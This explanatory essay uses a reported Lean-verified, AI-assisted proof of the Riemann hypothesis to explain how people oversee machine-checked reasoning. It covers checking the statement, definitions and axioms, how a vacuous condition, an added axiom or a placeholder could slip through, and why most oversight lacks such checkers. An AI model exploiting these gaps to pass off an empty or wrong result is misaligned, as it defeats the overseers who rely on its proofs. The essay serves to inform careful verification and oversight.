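In mathematics, a program can check every step with near certainty. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in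 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Checking this proof line by line would have taken one person about 26 years of full-time work at 11 seconds per line, the pace of students checking school arithmetic. People had to check only the formal statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms it assumes. These were much shorter than the proof, and they became the unit of explanation.

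The statement matters because Lean checks a proof against what someone has written, whether or not they meant it. Lean would accept a proof that 2 × (16 × 3 − 3 − 4) = 82, since the equation is true. But Janet never multiplied her eggs, and only a person who compares the equation with the story can see that it is the wrong theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has a formal version that takes only a few lines. For every complex number *s*, if

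- zeta of *s* is 0,
- *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, and
- *s* is not 1,

then the real part of *s* is ½. The last condition looks odd to a mathematician, because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes it. A reader has to recognise that this condition is harmless. A condition that no number satisfies would look similar on the page but would make the theorem empty, and Lean would accept a proof of it just as readily.

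The definitions need the same attention, because the statement is about the zeta function only if "zeta" in the file refers to the usual function. Mathlib's definition is technical, but a reader can check two familiar facts instead of working through it. Zeta should equal the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on when s has a real part above 1, and it should be smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, and Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta has them.

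Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could add the desired conclusion as an axiom, or fill a gap with a placeholder that Lean provides for unfinished work. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including that placeholder. Most of Mathlib relies on at most three standard axioms, so an unfamiliar one would stand out. People also have to trust the checking program, so it helps to run more than one.

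The length of the proof hardly affects any of this. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported computer checks that confirmed both the original proof and a version less than a two-hundredth as long, about 76,000 lines, posted on November 25. The shorter proof is more useful for understanding why the hypothesis is true, but a reader who only wants to know whether it is true has the same few lines to check in either case.

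Most oversight tasks have no checker like this. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that translating ordinary reasoning into Lean is difficult, and that building a formal proof often assumes somebody already knows the solution. Many questions also have no agreed formal statement. For example, nobody has defined "a suitable applicant" or "what the user wanted" precisely enough for a program to prove that a model's answer meets the definition.

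Even when an argument can be stated formally, its premises may be claims about the world. A model that recommends protected bike lanes could attach a proof that its advice follows from the injury figures and the assumption that the lanes caused the difference. Lean could confirm the inference, but the city's staff would still have to find out whether the figures are accurate and whether the safer streets were already quieter before the lanes were built.
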